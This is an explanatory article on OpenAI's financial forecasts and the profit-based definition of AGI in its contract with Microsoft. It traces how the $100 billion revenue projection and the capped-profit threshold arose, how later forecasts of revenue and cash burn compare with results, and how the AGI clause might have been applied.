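# OpenAI's projection of $100 billion in revenue by 2029 and the profit test for AGI

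## OpenAI's profit caps and its deal with Microsoft

Internal documents that reached the press in autumn 2024 showed that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, projected revenue of $100 billion for 2029. A year earlier, in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor at the time, had agreed on a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most paid work better than people can. OpenAI would pass the test once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its early investors. Those profits also came to about $100 billion, but as a total rather than a figure for one year, according to press reports recounted in Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

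News of the test came out in December 2024, a few months after the forecast, and people often confused the two $100 billion figures. The forecast is for one year's revenue, while the test concerns total profits for investors. A company could reach either figure without the other, since large sales can bring no profit and smaller profits can add up over many years. The profit figure and the need to define AGI in a commercial contract both came from the way OpenAI raised money in 2019.

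### Revenue, profit and cash

If a software company's monthly sales climb steadily from $1 million in January to $3 million in December, its annual revenue is $24 million, the total from the year's sales before costs are subtracted. In December the company could also announce annualized revenue, or a run rate, of $36 million, which is December's $3 million multiplied by twelve. It has not yet received $36 million from a year's sales, and it won't if customers leave in the new year.

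Suppose the company's costs for the same year are $30 million. Profit is revenue minus costs, so the company has lost $6 million. Its cash burn, the cash it spent beyond what the business brought in, can be larger. Suppose it paid $10 million that year for servers it expects to last five years. Its accountants count only a fifth of that price, $2 million, in the year's $30 million of costs. The company has therefore paid out $38 million, taken in $24 million and burned $14 million.

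A profit figure is also ambiguous without a time period, because "$5 million of profit" could be one year's result or the sum of ten. The $100 billion in the AGI test was cumulative profit, not tied to a particular year, while the $100 billion in the forecast was revenue for 2029 alone.

### The capped-profit company

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk launched OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Within three years, donations looked far too small for their plans. In an April 2025 court filing, OpenAI (2025) said its leaders had thought they would need $10 billion to develop AGI. Most of that was presumably for computing power and scarce researchers, whose costs OpenAI stresses in the filing. A nonprofit can't raise money by selling shares, and an ordinary company's shareholders expect as large a return as it can give them, which was hard to reconcile with a mission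 of benefiting humanity.

On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a hybrid company that would take investors' money while the nonprofit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a profit cap, and everything above it would belong to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance and expected the multiple to fall in later rounds as the work progressed.

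An investor who put in $10 million under a 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion, an example TechCrunch also used when the news broke. If the profits due on that stake reached $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

The caps had a side effect that became important later. An ordinary shareholder's claim has no ceiling, so nobody can name the most that a company's shareholders will ever receive. With caps, somebody can. Multiply each investor's money by that investor's multiple, then add up the results:

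Maximum total profits owed = (investment A × multiple A) + (investment B × multiple B) + …

The roughly $100 billion in the AGI test was a ceiling of this kind.

OpenAI's announcement also contained rules meant to keep financial interests from influencing decisions. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold stakes in the company at one time. Only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. Investors signed a statement that the company's obligation to its charter came first, even at the expense of their whole stake. An earlier term sheet, from August 2018, advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the partnership might never make a profit, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

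The caps would matter only if OpenAI's profits grew large enough to exceed them, in which case the nonprofit would collect the excess. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, reported OpenAI's view that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. But in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court filings, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and added, "I am not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic".

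These views are compatible. A 100-times cap has little effect on a company that does very well by ordinary standards, since a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion to reach it. The cap begins to limit returns when profits far exceed what ordinary companies earn, which is the case OpenAI had in mind when it designed the structure. For any smaller success, Hood's description seems about right.

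Later investors got lower multiples. According to a forum comment headed *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits", which would mean less than ten times the investment. The structure lasted until October 2025, when OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes this as a company that must advance its stated mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the change removed the caps and gave investors ordinary equity, which grows with the company's value.

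### What Microsoft paid and what it received

On July 22, 2019, four months after OpenAI announced the caps, Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment and a partnership to build computing systems for AGI. Microsoft was not part of the first round, which had the 100-times cap, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. In March 2021 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more, a deal that was not made public until January 2023. That month it made its largest commitment, of $10 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) gives the total through early 2023 as about $13 billion.

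Microsoft provided a good part of its investment as computing power rather than money OpenAI could spend freely. The 2019 agreement made Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. The Information reported that the deal included a large quantity of Azure credits, so OpenAI barely generated revenue for Azure despite its use of the servers. Much of the 2023 investment also took the form of computing power, according to Fortune (2023). This probably mattered less to OpenAI than it would have to another start-up, because computing was one of the main things it needed money for.

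In exchange, Microsoft got a licence to use OpenAI's technology commercially, which it used to build products such as Copilot. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, reported that this access ran through 2030, with an exception for AGI. Azure got a customer whose computing needs were growing very fast. OpenAI also agreed to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports put at 20%. Since the share is calculated before costs, Microsoft can collect it even in a year when OpenAI loses money.

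A person familiar with the 2023 deal told Fortune that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a preset cap. Profits beyond what OpenAI owed to investors and employees would still go to the nonprofit. When it announced the deal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that it was still a capped-profit company governed by the nonprofit.

Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, but the partnership agreement required investors' approval for major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, and weighted their votes by how much they had contributed. GeekWire found that Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of total contributions, which gave it an effective veto.

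Court testimony in May 2026 revealed a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from its president, Brad Smith. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on the $13 billion investment, or about seven times the money. GeekWire reported that a footnote added an annual increase of 20% from 2025, which could roughly double the return within four years. Four annual increases of 20% would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion.

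GeekWire called the $92 billion a projection and Bloomberg Law called it a target, so the reporting doesn't establish that it was Microsoft's cap. Still, a cap of seven times its investment would fit Altman's remark about single digits. If the cap was near $92 billion, Microsoft's claim made up most of the roughly $100 billion owed to early investors as a group. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed the figures in court but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

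### Why the licence stopped at AGI

Hood also noted in 2019 that, if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure's sales than from any capped return. The cap limited what Microsoft could receive as an investor in OpenAI, but not what it could earn by renting out servers or selling its own products with OpenAI's models inside them. If the licence had also covered AGI, Microsoft could have profited from AGI without limit, however low its cap.

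That would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles dated April 9, 2018. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also commits OpenAI to using any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power". Technology that fits the charter's definition could do most of the work people now do for pay, so a company with exclusive commercial rights to it would have a claim on a very large part of the economy.

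OpenAI therefore limited what it would license. In a post on the day of the 2019 investment, OpenAI (2019) said that it needed a great deal of capital for computing power and that building a product to cover the cost would mean changing its focus. It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for commercializing them. Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman, told Kahn that licensing was meant to fund the work on AGI, and that OpenAI would not license even pre-AGI technology if doing so went against the mission.

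The terms that would end some of Microsoft's rights if OpenAI reached AGI became known as the AGI clause. OpenAI's board would decide whether the technology had reached AGI, and could then cut off Microsoft's access. This was an odd risk for an investor to accept, because OpenAI's progress would bring Microsoft closer to losing the use of the technology. Yet Holmes and colleagues reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause when they negotiated it in 2019.

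The wording of the contract stayed confidential for almost seven years, until May 2026, when it became public as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the nonprofit mission. Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, reported that the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This is the charter's definition, changed from plural to singular. In its post on the investment, OpenAI described AGI differently, as a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. That description is more about knowledge than jobs.

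Some vagueness in a definition like this does little harm in a charter, where it states an ambition, but in a contract the definition determines when one company loses access to another's technology. It does not specify which work counts as economically valuable, how to measure "most" of it, or whether a system must already be doing the work or only be capable of it. As Willison remarks, an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs something more concrete, and in 2023 the two companies chose a sum of money.

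## The 2024 revenue forecast and how it has held up

In September 2024 OpenAI wanted to raise about $7 billion and showed potential investors its financial projections. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reports that the documents, which The New York Times saw, put revenue at $3.7 billion for 2024, $11.6 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2029. CNBC separately confirmed the revenue and loss forecasts. OpenAI was using these numbers to attract investors, so it had a strong incentive to make them look good. By early October it had raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecast Suggests Five Years Until Profit*.

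Weinberg (2024) gave a more detailed account in The Information on October 9. *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* reported how much OpenAI expected to lose before it made a profit and which products would bring in revenue.

### Where the $100 billion would come from

OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in $55 billion in 2029, and products it did not yet sell to bring in nearly $25 billion, according to Siegler's *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, which quotes The Information's report at length. That leaves about $20 billion for the API, through which developers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* gives nearly the same split, though it presents the 2024 projections as new.

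The ChatGPT figure relied partly on higher prices. Ma reported that OpenAI planned to raise the $20 monthly subscription to $22 by the end of 2024 and to $44 within five years. ChatGPT's revenue had to grow about twentyfold from $2.7 billion in 2024, so even with prices 2.2 times as high, the number of paying customers would have to grow roughly ninefold.

Unreleased products were the most speculative part of the forecast, and Siegler's comment on them was "literally who knows?" Candidates included agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), a research assistant, a video generator, a search engine and software for robots.

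For the total to go from $3.7 billion to $100 billion in five years, revenue has to nearly double every year:

(100 ÷ 3.7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.93, or 93% a year

OpenAI expected the growth to come early. Revenue would more than triple in 2025, after which 71% a year would be enough.

### The losses on the way

OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 and as much as $14 billion in 2026. It projected total losses of $44 billion from 2023 to 2028, followed by its first profit in 2029, when it would earn $14 billion on $100 billion of revenue. At that rate, OpenAI would need just over seven years to earn $100 billion in profit, not counting the earlier losses.

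These figures leave out stock compensation, the shares employees receive as part of their pay. It uses no cash, but The Information described it as one of OpenAI's biggest expenses. The figures may also leave out some computing costs. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show* points out that Microsoft seemed to be covering part of the cloud bill with credits, and that the projections might not fully include the data centres and custom chips OpenAI was planning.

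Even the date of the first profit depends on the accounting. Siegler mentions that OpenAI also projected a profit for 2026, apparently by spreading the cost of training a model over several years, as companies do with the price of a server.

### How the forecast changed

OpenAI soon raised its projections. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly plans to grow revenue from $4 billion to $174 billion* gives the April 2025 version, which projected $125 billion for 2029. That autumn, The Decoder published figures that put revenue at $100 billion in 2028, rather than 2029. In a podcast released on October 31, the investor Brad Gerstner suggested that OpenAI might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029, and Altman cut in, "How about '27?" (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*).

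That looked like bravado for about a year. In February 2026 OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2027 was only $62 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, but its forecast for 2030 was more than $280 billion (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reported that by December 2026 the company was telling investors to expect about $105 billion in 2027. Dina also cites a July 2026 presentation, described by the Financial Times, in which OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in from 2026 to 2030.

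| Date of forecast | Projected annual revenue | First year at $100 billion | Projected cash burn for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2024 | $11.6 billion in 2025, $100 billion in 2029 | 2029 | — |
| April 2025 | $29 billion in 2026, $54 billion in 2027, $86 billion in 2028, $125 billion in 2029, $174 billion in 2030 | 2029 | about $8 billion |
| Autumn 2025 | $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027, about $100 billion in 2028, $145 billion in 2029, $200 billion in 2030 | 2028 | $17 billion |
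| October 2025 (Altman's remark) | — | 2027 | — |
| February 2026 | $30 billion in 2026, $62 billion in 2027, over $280 billion in 2030 | 2028 at the earliest | $25 billion |
| July 2026 | — | — | part of $278 billion for 2026–2030 |
| December 2026 | $35 billion in 2026, $105 billion in 2027 | 2027 | $45 billion |

OpenAI later projected that it would reach $100 billion in revenue two years sooner, but also that it would burn cash for longer. In April 2025 it expected to bring in $12 billion more cash than it spent in 2029. By autumn it expected to burn $8 billion in 2029, and by February 2026 it expected to burn $51 billion that year and not reach positive cash flow until 2030.

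### Agents, advertising and business customers

The April 2025 increase came entirely from businesses that barely existed. OpenAI had slightly lowered its 2029 forecast for ChatGPT subscriptions, to $50 billion, and its API forecast was close to the earlier one. But it now expected almost $30 billion from agents, priced at $2,000 to $20,000 a month, and $25 billion from free ChatGPT users, through advertising or commissions on purchases. The Japanese investor SoftBank planned to put $3 billion a year into the agent products, as much as OpenAI expected from agents in all of 2025.

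By autumn OpenAI had cut its forecast for revenue from agents from $3 billion to $1 billion for 2025, and from $6 billion to $3 billion for 2026. It made up the difference by expecting more revenue from ChatGPT subscriptions, which were selling faster than planned, and from free users.

Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* reports that OpenAI told investors it expected advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. Advertising would supply more than a third of the company's revenue in 2030. The forecast assumes 2.75 billion weekly users, about three times as many as ChatGPT had in early 2026.

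OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026. By August, they were bringing in an annualized $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. OpenAI will probably miss its first advertising target, $2.5 billion in 2026, by a wide margin, since reaching it would have required an average of more than $200 million a month from January.

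Sales to business customers have done much better. In February 2026 OpenAI expected ChatGPT Enterprise and related sales to companies to grow from $2 billion in 2025 to $70 billion in 2030. Sacra found that business customers of all kinds supplied more than half of revenue by August, and OpenAI says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter.

### Revenue so far

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, 13% above the figure it had shown investors in September 2024. It was also slightly above the $12.7 billion company forecast that Quartz reported in June 2025.

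The lead has since widened. With growth of 71% a year from the original 2025 forecast, revenue would have reached about $20 billion in 2026 and $34 billion in 2027. OpenAI now expects $35 billion for 2026, which puts it about a year ahead of that path. According to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and expects nearly $13 billion in the fourth, roughly what it made in all of 2025.

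The run rate is harder to follow because press reports between August and October 2026 differed widely. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) put the August figure above $40 billion and called it roughly double the rate at the end of 2025. On September 29, Axios reported almost $70 billion. Nine days later, the Financial Times reported that the rate had been approaching $50 billion at the end of September.

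The difference lay mostly in how to count sales made through other companies. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the provider keeps $40 and passes on $60, OpenAI can record either the $60 as revenue or the full $100 as revenue and the provider's $40 as a cost. Its profit is the same either way, but the second method makes its revenue two-thirds larger. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, counts such sales in full. The $70 billion figure came from an attempt to compare the two companies directly, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026).

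The origin of the higher figure is less clear. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and The Information's source said it came from one investor's estimate. Reuters, however, reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the number to investors.

The $50 billion figure is better than $70 billion for judging OpenAI's own forecasts. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter is a pace of $40 billion a year, which fits a run rate that climbed to nearly $50 billion by the quarter's end. A rate of $70 billion would bring in $17.5 billion a quarter, far more than OpenAI expects for the last three months of 2026. Also, since about April 2026, OpenAI has received nothing when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Azure customers, so counting those sales in full would add money that goes to Microsoft.

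Even the lower figure depends on a forecast, because OpenAI combines what it earns from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

In October OpenAI told investors that it expected a true run rate of at least $70 billion by the end of the year. At the end of November the rate was still about $50 billion, around 20% below the company's internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's sources blamed much of the shortfall on the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 model. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its advertising business was expanding quickly.

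Two flat months are weak evidence about 2029, but they make the forecast for 2027 look very ambitious. If the run rate stayed at $50 billion, OpenAI would bring in $50 billion in revenue in 2027, less than half of the $105 billion it has told investors to expect. To reach $105 billion, its run rate would have to grow by about 11% every month, from $50 billion to around $175 billion by the end of the year.

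### Cash burn far above plan

OpenAI's spending forecasts have been much less accurate. The company burned $8 billion in 2025, close to plan, and only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but spending then accelerated. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* puts the 2026 total roughly 80% above the company's February forecast. That total is more than five times the April 2025 estimate. The main causes are large computing contracts and hardware development, including a custom chip and a consumer device.

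Part of the overrun may be due to timing. In February OpenAI expected to burn $82 billion over 2026 and 2027 combined. By December that total had risen only to $85 billion, because OpenAI had lowered its estimate for 2027 from $57 billion to $40 billion. The lower 2027 estimate presumably depends on revenue tripling. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, so it can also afford a bad year.

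The longer-term forecast has worsened more clearly. The total net burn projected for 2026 to 2030 rose from $179 billion in the February forecasts to $278 billion in the July presentation, although the two documents may not count exactly the same costs.

### Were the sceptics right?

When the April 2025 forecast came out, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron complained that The Information had accepted OpenAI's claims without question. Battelle (2025) agreed in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* Battelle put the 2029 figure at $129 billion, slightly above the $125 billion in other accounts. Reaching it would require revenue to more than double every year for five years, which Battelle called "fantasy".

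The sceptics have been wrong about revenue so far. OpenAI's sales grew by about 250% in 2025 and, if the fourth quarter goes as expected, will have grown by almost 170% in 2026. The growth it still needs is much slower. From $35 billion, OpenAI must grow by 42% a year to reach $100 billion in 2029, and by 54% a year to reach the $129 billion that Battelle found implausible. Those rates are still high for a company of this size, and a stalled run rate is a reason for caution, but they are no longer implausible.

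Doubts about costs have held up better. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports a loss of about $38.5 billion for 2025, based on audited accounts that Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. That figure overstates how badly the business itself did. Gadget Review's *OpenAI’s $34 Billion Burn* lists revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, a gap of about $21 billion, so the remaining $17.6 billion or so must have come from other items. But in the third quarter of 2026 alone, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, including stock compensation. Its 2024 projections, which excluded stock compensation, had allowed for a loss of $14 billion in the whole year.

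Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, advised OpenAI to stop issuing long-range forecasts, arguing that nobody could take projections for 2030 seriously. He recalled the investor Jim Chanos's suggestion that they were "just guesses". OpenAI's record only partly supports this criticism. Its revenue forecast for 2026 rose only from $29 billion in April 2025 to $30 billion in February 2026, and the company is likely to beat both figures. But its estimate of cash burn for the same year proved badly wrong within ten months.

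OpenAI's revenue could well reach the forecast $100 billion by 2029 or earlier, but the $14 billion profit forecast for that year looks doubtful. HSBC estimated in November 2025 that OpenAI would still be unprofitable in 2030, according to Fortune (2025), and in February 2026 OpenAI itself forecast that it would burn $51 billion in 2029.

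## How the contract made AGI depend on expected profits

The 2023 profit test became public in December 2024, when The Information described an agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had not disclosed. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its first investors, including Microsoft. According to the passage Willison quotes, The Information found this definition in documents OpenAI had given to investors, which put those profits at about $100 billion.

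The words "only when" make the profits a necessary condition but leave room for others. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the test as an addition to the charter's definition, so OpenAI's systems would have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and produce the profits. On that account, a hugely profitable chatbot that couldn't do most people's jobs wouldn't count as AGI, and neither would a system that could do those jobs but had no prospect of earning $100 billion.

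The 2023 text does not seem to have been published. The contract released as a trial exhibit was the 2019 one, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). The available information about the 2023 wording comes from the investor documents, people who spoke to reporters, and testimony about other parts of the deal.

### From a declaration of AGI to the end of Microsoft's rights

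WIRED reported in July 2025 that OpenAI's board would first decide whether a system met the charter's definition of AGI. The board would not need Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft could contest the decision only in court.

This gave OpenAI considerable freedom. Its executives discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Futurism. Programming is a small part of all economically valuable work, so the claim would have been an exaggeration. But Microsoft would have had to persuade a judge of that using the charter's vague definition.

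OpenAI next had to show that it had reached "sufficient AGI", the contract's name for systems capable of generating the profits owed to early investors. Microsoft had to agree, but could not "unreasonably" refuse, which in contracts generally means that a party needs a good reason related to the purpose of the approval. Microsoft could presumably have refused because it thought OpenAI's profit estimates were too optimistic, but not because it wanted to keep the technology.

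After that, OpenAI could stop giving Microsoft access to its models. WIRED also reported that the contract barred Microsoft from building AGI itself. This made the possible loss much more serious, because Microsoft had relied on OpenAI for technology it might otherwise have developed and could not start a rival AGI project to prepare for losing access.

Accounts conflict on what Microsoft stood to lose before 2030. Holmes and colleagues wrote that the only risk to Microsoft's access was that OpenAI's board would decide AGI had been achieved. But according to The Decoder, a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo said that the 2023 deal had widened Microsoft's access to include AGI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*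 (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

Most of this would be consistent if the 2019 licence stopped at AGI and the 2023 licence continued until sufficient AGI. Microsoft could then have used a system that met the charter's definition until OpenAI also passed the profit test. This reading fits Molo's description and explains why Microsoft would want a second test, but it does not fit the source who said that access was guaranteed to 2030. If that source was right, the clause had little effect before the licence was due to expire, and it is hard to see why the companies later fought over it.

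Accounts also differ on how Microsoft viewed the original clause. Holmes and colleagues reported that its executives had few reservations, and added that people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy in 2019. The Journal's sources described executives who never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but accepted it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Different executives may well have held different views. By 2023, Microsoft had much better reasons to ask for a say, because ChatGPT had made rapid progress easier to imagine and the company was about to commit another $10 billion.

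### Where the $100 billion came from

Most of the money would have gone to Microsoft. The $92 billion return in its January 2023 board memo was formally called a "target redemption amount", according to Luciano-Adams, who also reports testimony explaining the term.

David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a witness for Musk's side, testified that investors had such targets and that the nonprofit would get any profits left after OpenAI had paid investors those amounts. The target therefore capped Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits at $92 billion, though Microsoft might never receive that much.

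That leaves about $8 billion of the $100 billion for other early investors. A rough check gives a similar total. Microsoft's first $1 billion made up 85% of contributions to the company, so everyone else had put in about $176 million. With a cap of 100 times their investment, they could receive up to $17.6 billion, which together with Microsoft's $92 billion makes about $110 billion. The total would be lower if some had smaller multiples. The University of Michigan did get the full multiple, with a target of $2 billion on its $20 million stake, according to a court exhibit reported by The Next Web.

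The test for sufficient AGI covered only the earliest investors. Schizer said that OpenAI needed to make $275 billion to pay all of its investors their targets under the 2023 agreement. A test that covered all of them would have set the threshold almost three times as high.

The threshold may also have risen over time. Microsoft's target was due to rise with inflation, on top of 20% annual increases from 2025. The first 20% increase alone would add $18.4 billion, more than the $14 billion profit OpenAI had forecast for 2029. The Information described the test in terms of what investors were owed, so the profits needed for sufficient AGI would presumably have risen too, at least until OpenAI's restructuring removed the caps in October 2025.

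### How the figure was misread

The Information's article was behind a paywall, and many people learned about the test from summaries. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the $100 billion was annual profit, while acknowledging that it was written without access to the original. That would make the test much harder to meet than if the $100 billion were total profit. A company that keeps 30% of its revenue as profit needs $333 billion in sales to earn $100 billion in a year, and as of February 2026, OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 was only somewhat above $280 billion. If the test counts total profit, the company can spread those sales over any number of years.

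Some reports also wrongly said that the test required profits already earned, rather than the ability to earn them. Heise's *General artificial intelligence* reported that a model would count as AGI as soon as it generated at least $100 billion in profit. The Decoder also wrote that the systems needed to "generate" the returns, and inferred from OpenAI's expected first profit in 2029 that the threshold could be many years away. Under the wording Willison quotes, OpenAI could in principle have passed the test before it made any profit.

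The Next Web made a similar mistake about Michigan, crediting the university with a hundred-to-one return. The university could receive at most $2 billion under the 2023 terms, and the exhibit does not show that OpenAI had paid that amount.

OpenAI told investors to expect $100 billion in revenue and $14 billion in profit in 2029. That profit is about a seventh of the $100 billion that the early investors were owed. Confusing the two $100 billion figures makes the profit test look easier than it was, and wrongly suggests that OpenAI told investors to expect AGI in 2029.

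### How long it would take to earn the money

The forecast can be turned into a date for $100 billion in total profits, given a profit margin, which is the share of revenue that remains after costs. If annual revenue stays at $100 billion from 2029, then:

Years needed = $100 billion ÷ ($100 billion × profit margin) = 1 ÷ profit margin

The margins in the table are illustrative, and the calculation ignores OpenAI's earlier losses. The last column uses the higher forecast from autumn 2025, with revenue of $145 billion in 2029 and $200 billion in 2030.

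| Profit margin | Yearly profit on $100 billion of revenue | Years to reach $100 billion in total | Date reached, starting in January 2029 | Total profit for 2029 and 2030 on the autumn 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | 10 | end of 2038 | $34.5 billion |
| 20% | $20 billion | 5 | end of 2033 | $69 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion | 3.3 | spring of 2032 | $103.5 billion |

If revenue stayed constant, even a 30% margin would be too low to reach the total before Microsoft's access was due to end in 2030. OpenAI would need to keep half its revenue as profit in both years.

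Under the autumn 2025 forecast, OpenAI could just barely make $100 billion in profit over the two years. Revenue would total $345 billion, so its profit margin would have to be at least 29%. That is about double the 14% OpenAI originally forecast for 2029, and in the autumn 2025 projections the company was still burning $8 billion in cash that year. If OpenAI first had to recover the $44 billion it had expected to lose from 2023 to 2028, it would need $144 billion in profit.

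Thurrott concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever" and that the clause was decidedly in Microsoft's favour. That would be about right if the contract had required profits already earned, because OpenAI would then have had almost no chance of reaching sufficient AGI in time.

### When a forecast becomes evidence

According to WIRED, however, OpenAI needed only evidence that its systems would generate the profits. Such evidence would have to include estimates of future sales and costs, which OpenAI was already making and showing to investors. A revenue forecast could therefore have become part of OpenAI's case that it had achieved AGI. This is an inference from the reported terms, and neither company is known to have used a forecast this way.

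Suppose OpenAI had presented its autumn 2025 projections to Microsoft, together with an expected profit margin of 20%. Its profits would total $69 billion by the end of 2030. If revenue then stayed at $200 billion a year, OpenAI would earn another $40 billion annually, and its total profit would pass $100 billion in the autumn of 2031. Years before earning any of that money, OpenAI could have argued that it had the ability to generate the required total.

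Microsoft could reasonably have objected that the test concerned systems OpenAI "has developed", while a forecast for the whole company includes products that don't exist yet. In the 2024 version, nearly $25 billion of the revenue for 2029 was expected to come from products OpenAI was not yet selling, and much of the rest presumably depended on better models. To show what an existing system could earn, OpenAI would have had to separate that system's sales from those of its successors. Microsoft could also have pointed to costs, which OpenAI has predicted much less accurately than revenue.

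The lack of a time limit in the reported wording is a bigger problem, because it makes the test rather easy to pass. A system that earns $5 billion a year in profit would reach $100 billion after twenty years, but few people would call it AGI on those grounds. If only profits up to 2030 counted, OpenAI would have needed something close to the most favourable case in the table. Lawyers for the two companies could therefore have reached opposite conclusions from the same revenue forecast.

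It is also unclear whose profits had to reach $100 billion. The press generally took the threshold to mean OpenAI's own profit, but a test based on what investors would receive could have required far more, because early investors were entitled to only part of what OpenAI earned. Microsoft was reportedly due nearly half of the returns until it reached its cap. At exactly half, OpenAI would have had to distribute $184 billion for Microsoft to receive $92 billion.

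An optimistic projection helps a company raise money, and under this contract it could also have helped OpenAI argue that Microsoft's rights should end. Microsoft had good reason as an investor to hope that the projections were right, but to keep its rights to OpenAI's technology it would have had to argue that they were too high.

### Does it make sense to define AGI by profit?

Thurrott called the test "patently ludicrous". On this view, AGI is a technical term, and people can find out whether a system qualifies by using it. If Microsoft and OpenAI wanted their partnership to depend on profits, they could have written that into the contract without mentioning AGI.

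Profit is a poor measure of intelligence. Software with no general ability can make a lot of money if it has many users and low costs. OpenAI later projected $100 billion in advertising revenue for 2030, and the profit from those ads would depend heavily on the size of ChatGPT's audience. This problem is less serious if the charter's definition also had to be met, as The Decoder reported, because profit alone would not be enough.

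The opposite case, in which a system can do most human work but earns little, is harder to answer. The system might cost too much to run, rivals with equally good systems might force prices down, or governments might restrict its use. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* raises a related problem for the charter's definition, which is how to measure a system's economic value if legal or ethical concerns slow its use. A profit test has the same problem, and its result also depends on everything else that affects a company's earnings.

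The best defence of the test is that a contract needs a standard a court can apply. Reuters compares the AGI clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out to insurers after disasters such as hurricanes. Vague terms in early bonds led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight after a hurricane in 2008. Later bonds used triggers that were easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, companies that buy experimental drugs may make part of the price depend on regulatory approval by a certain date.

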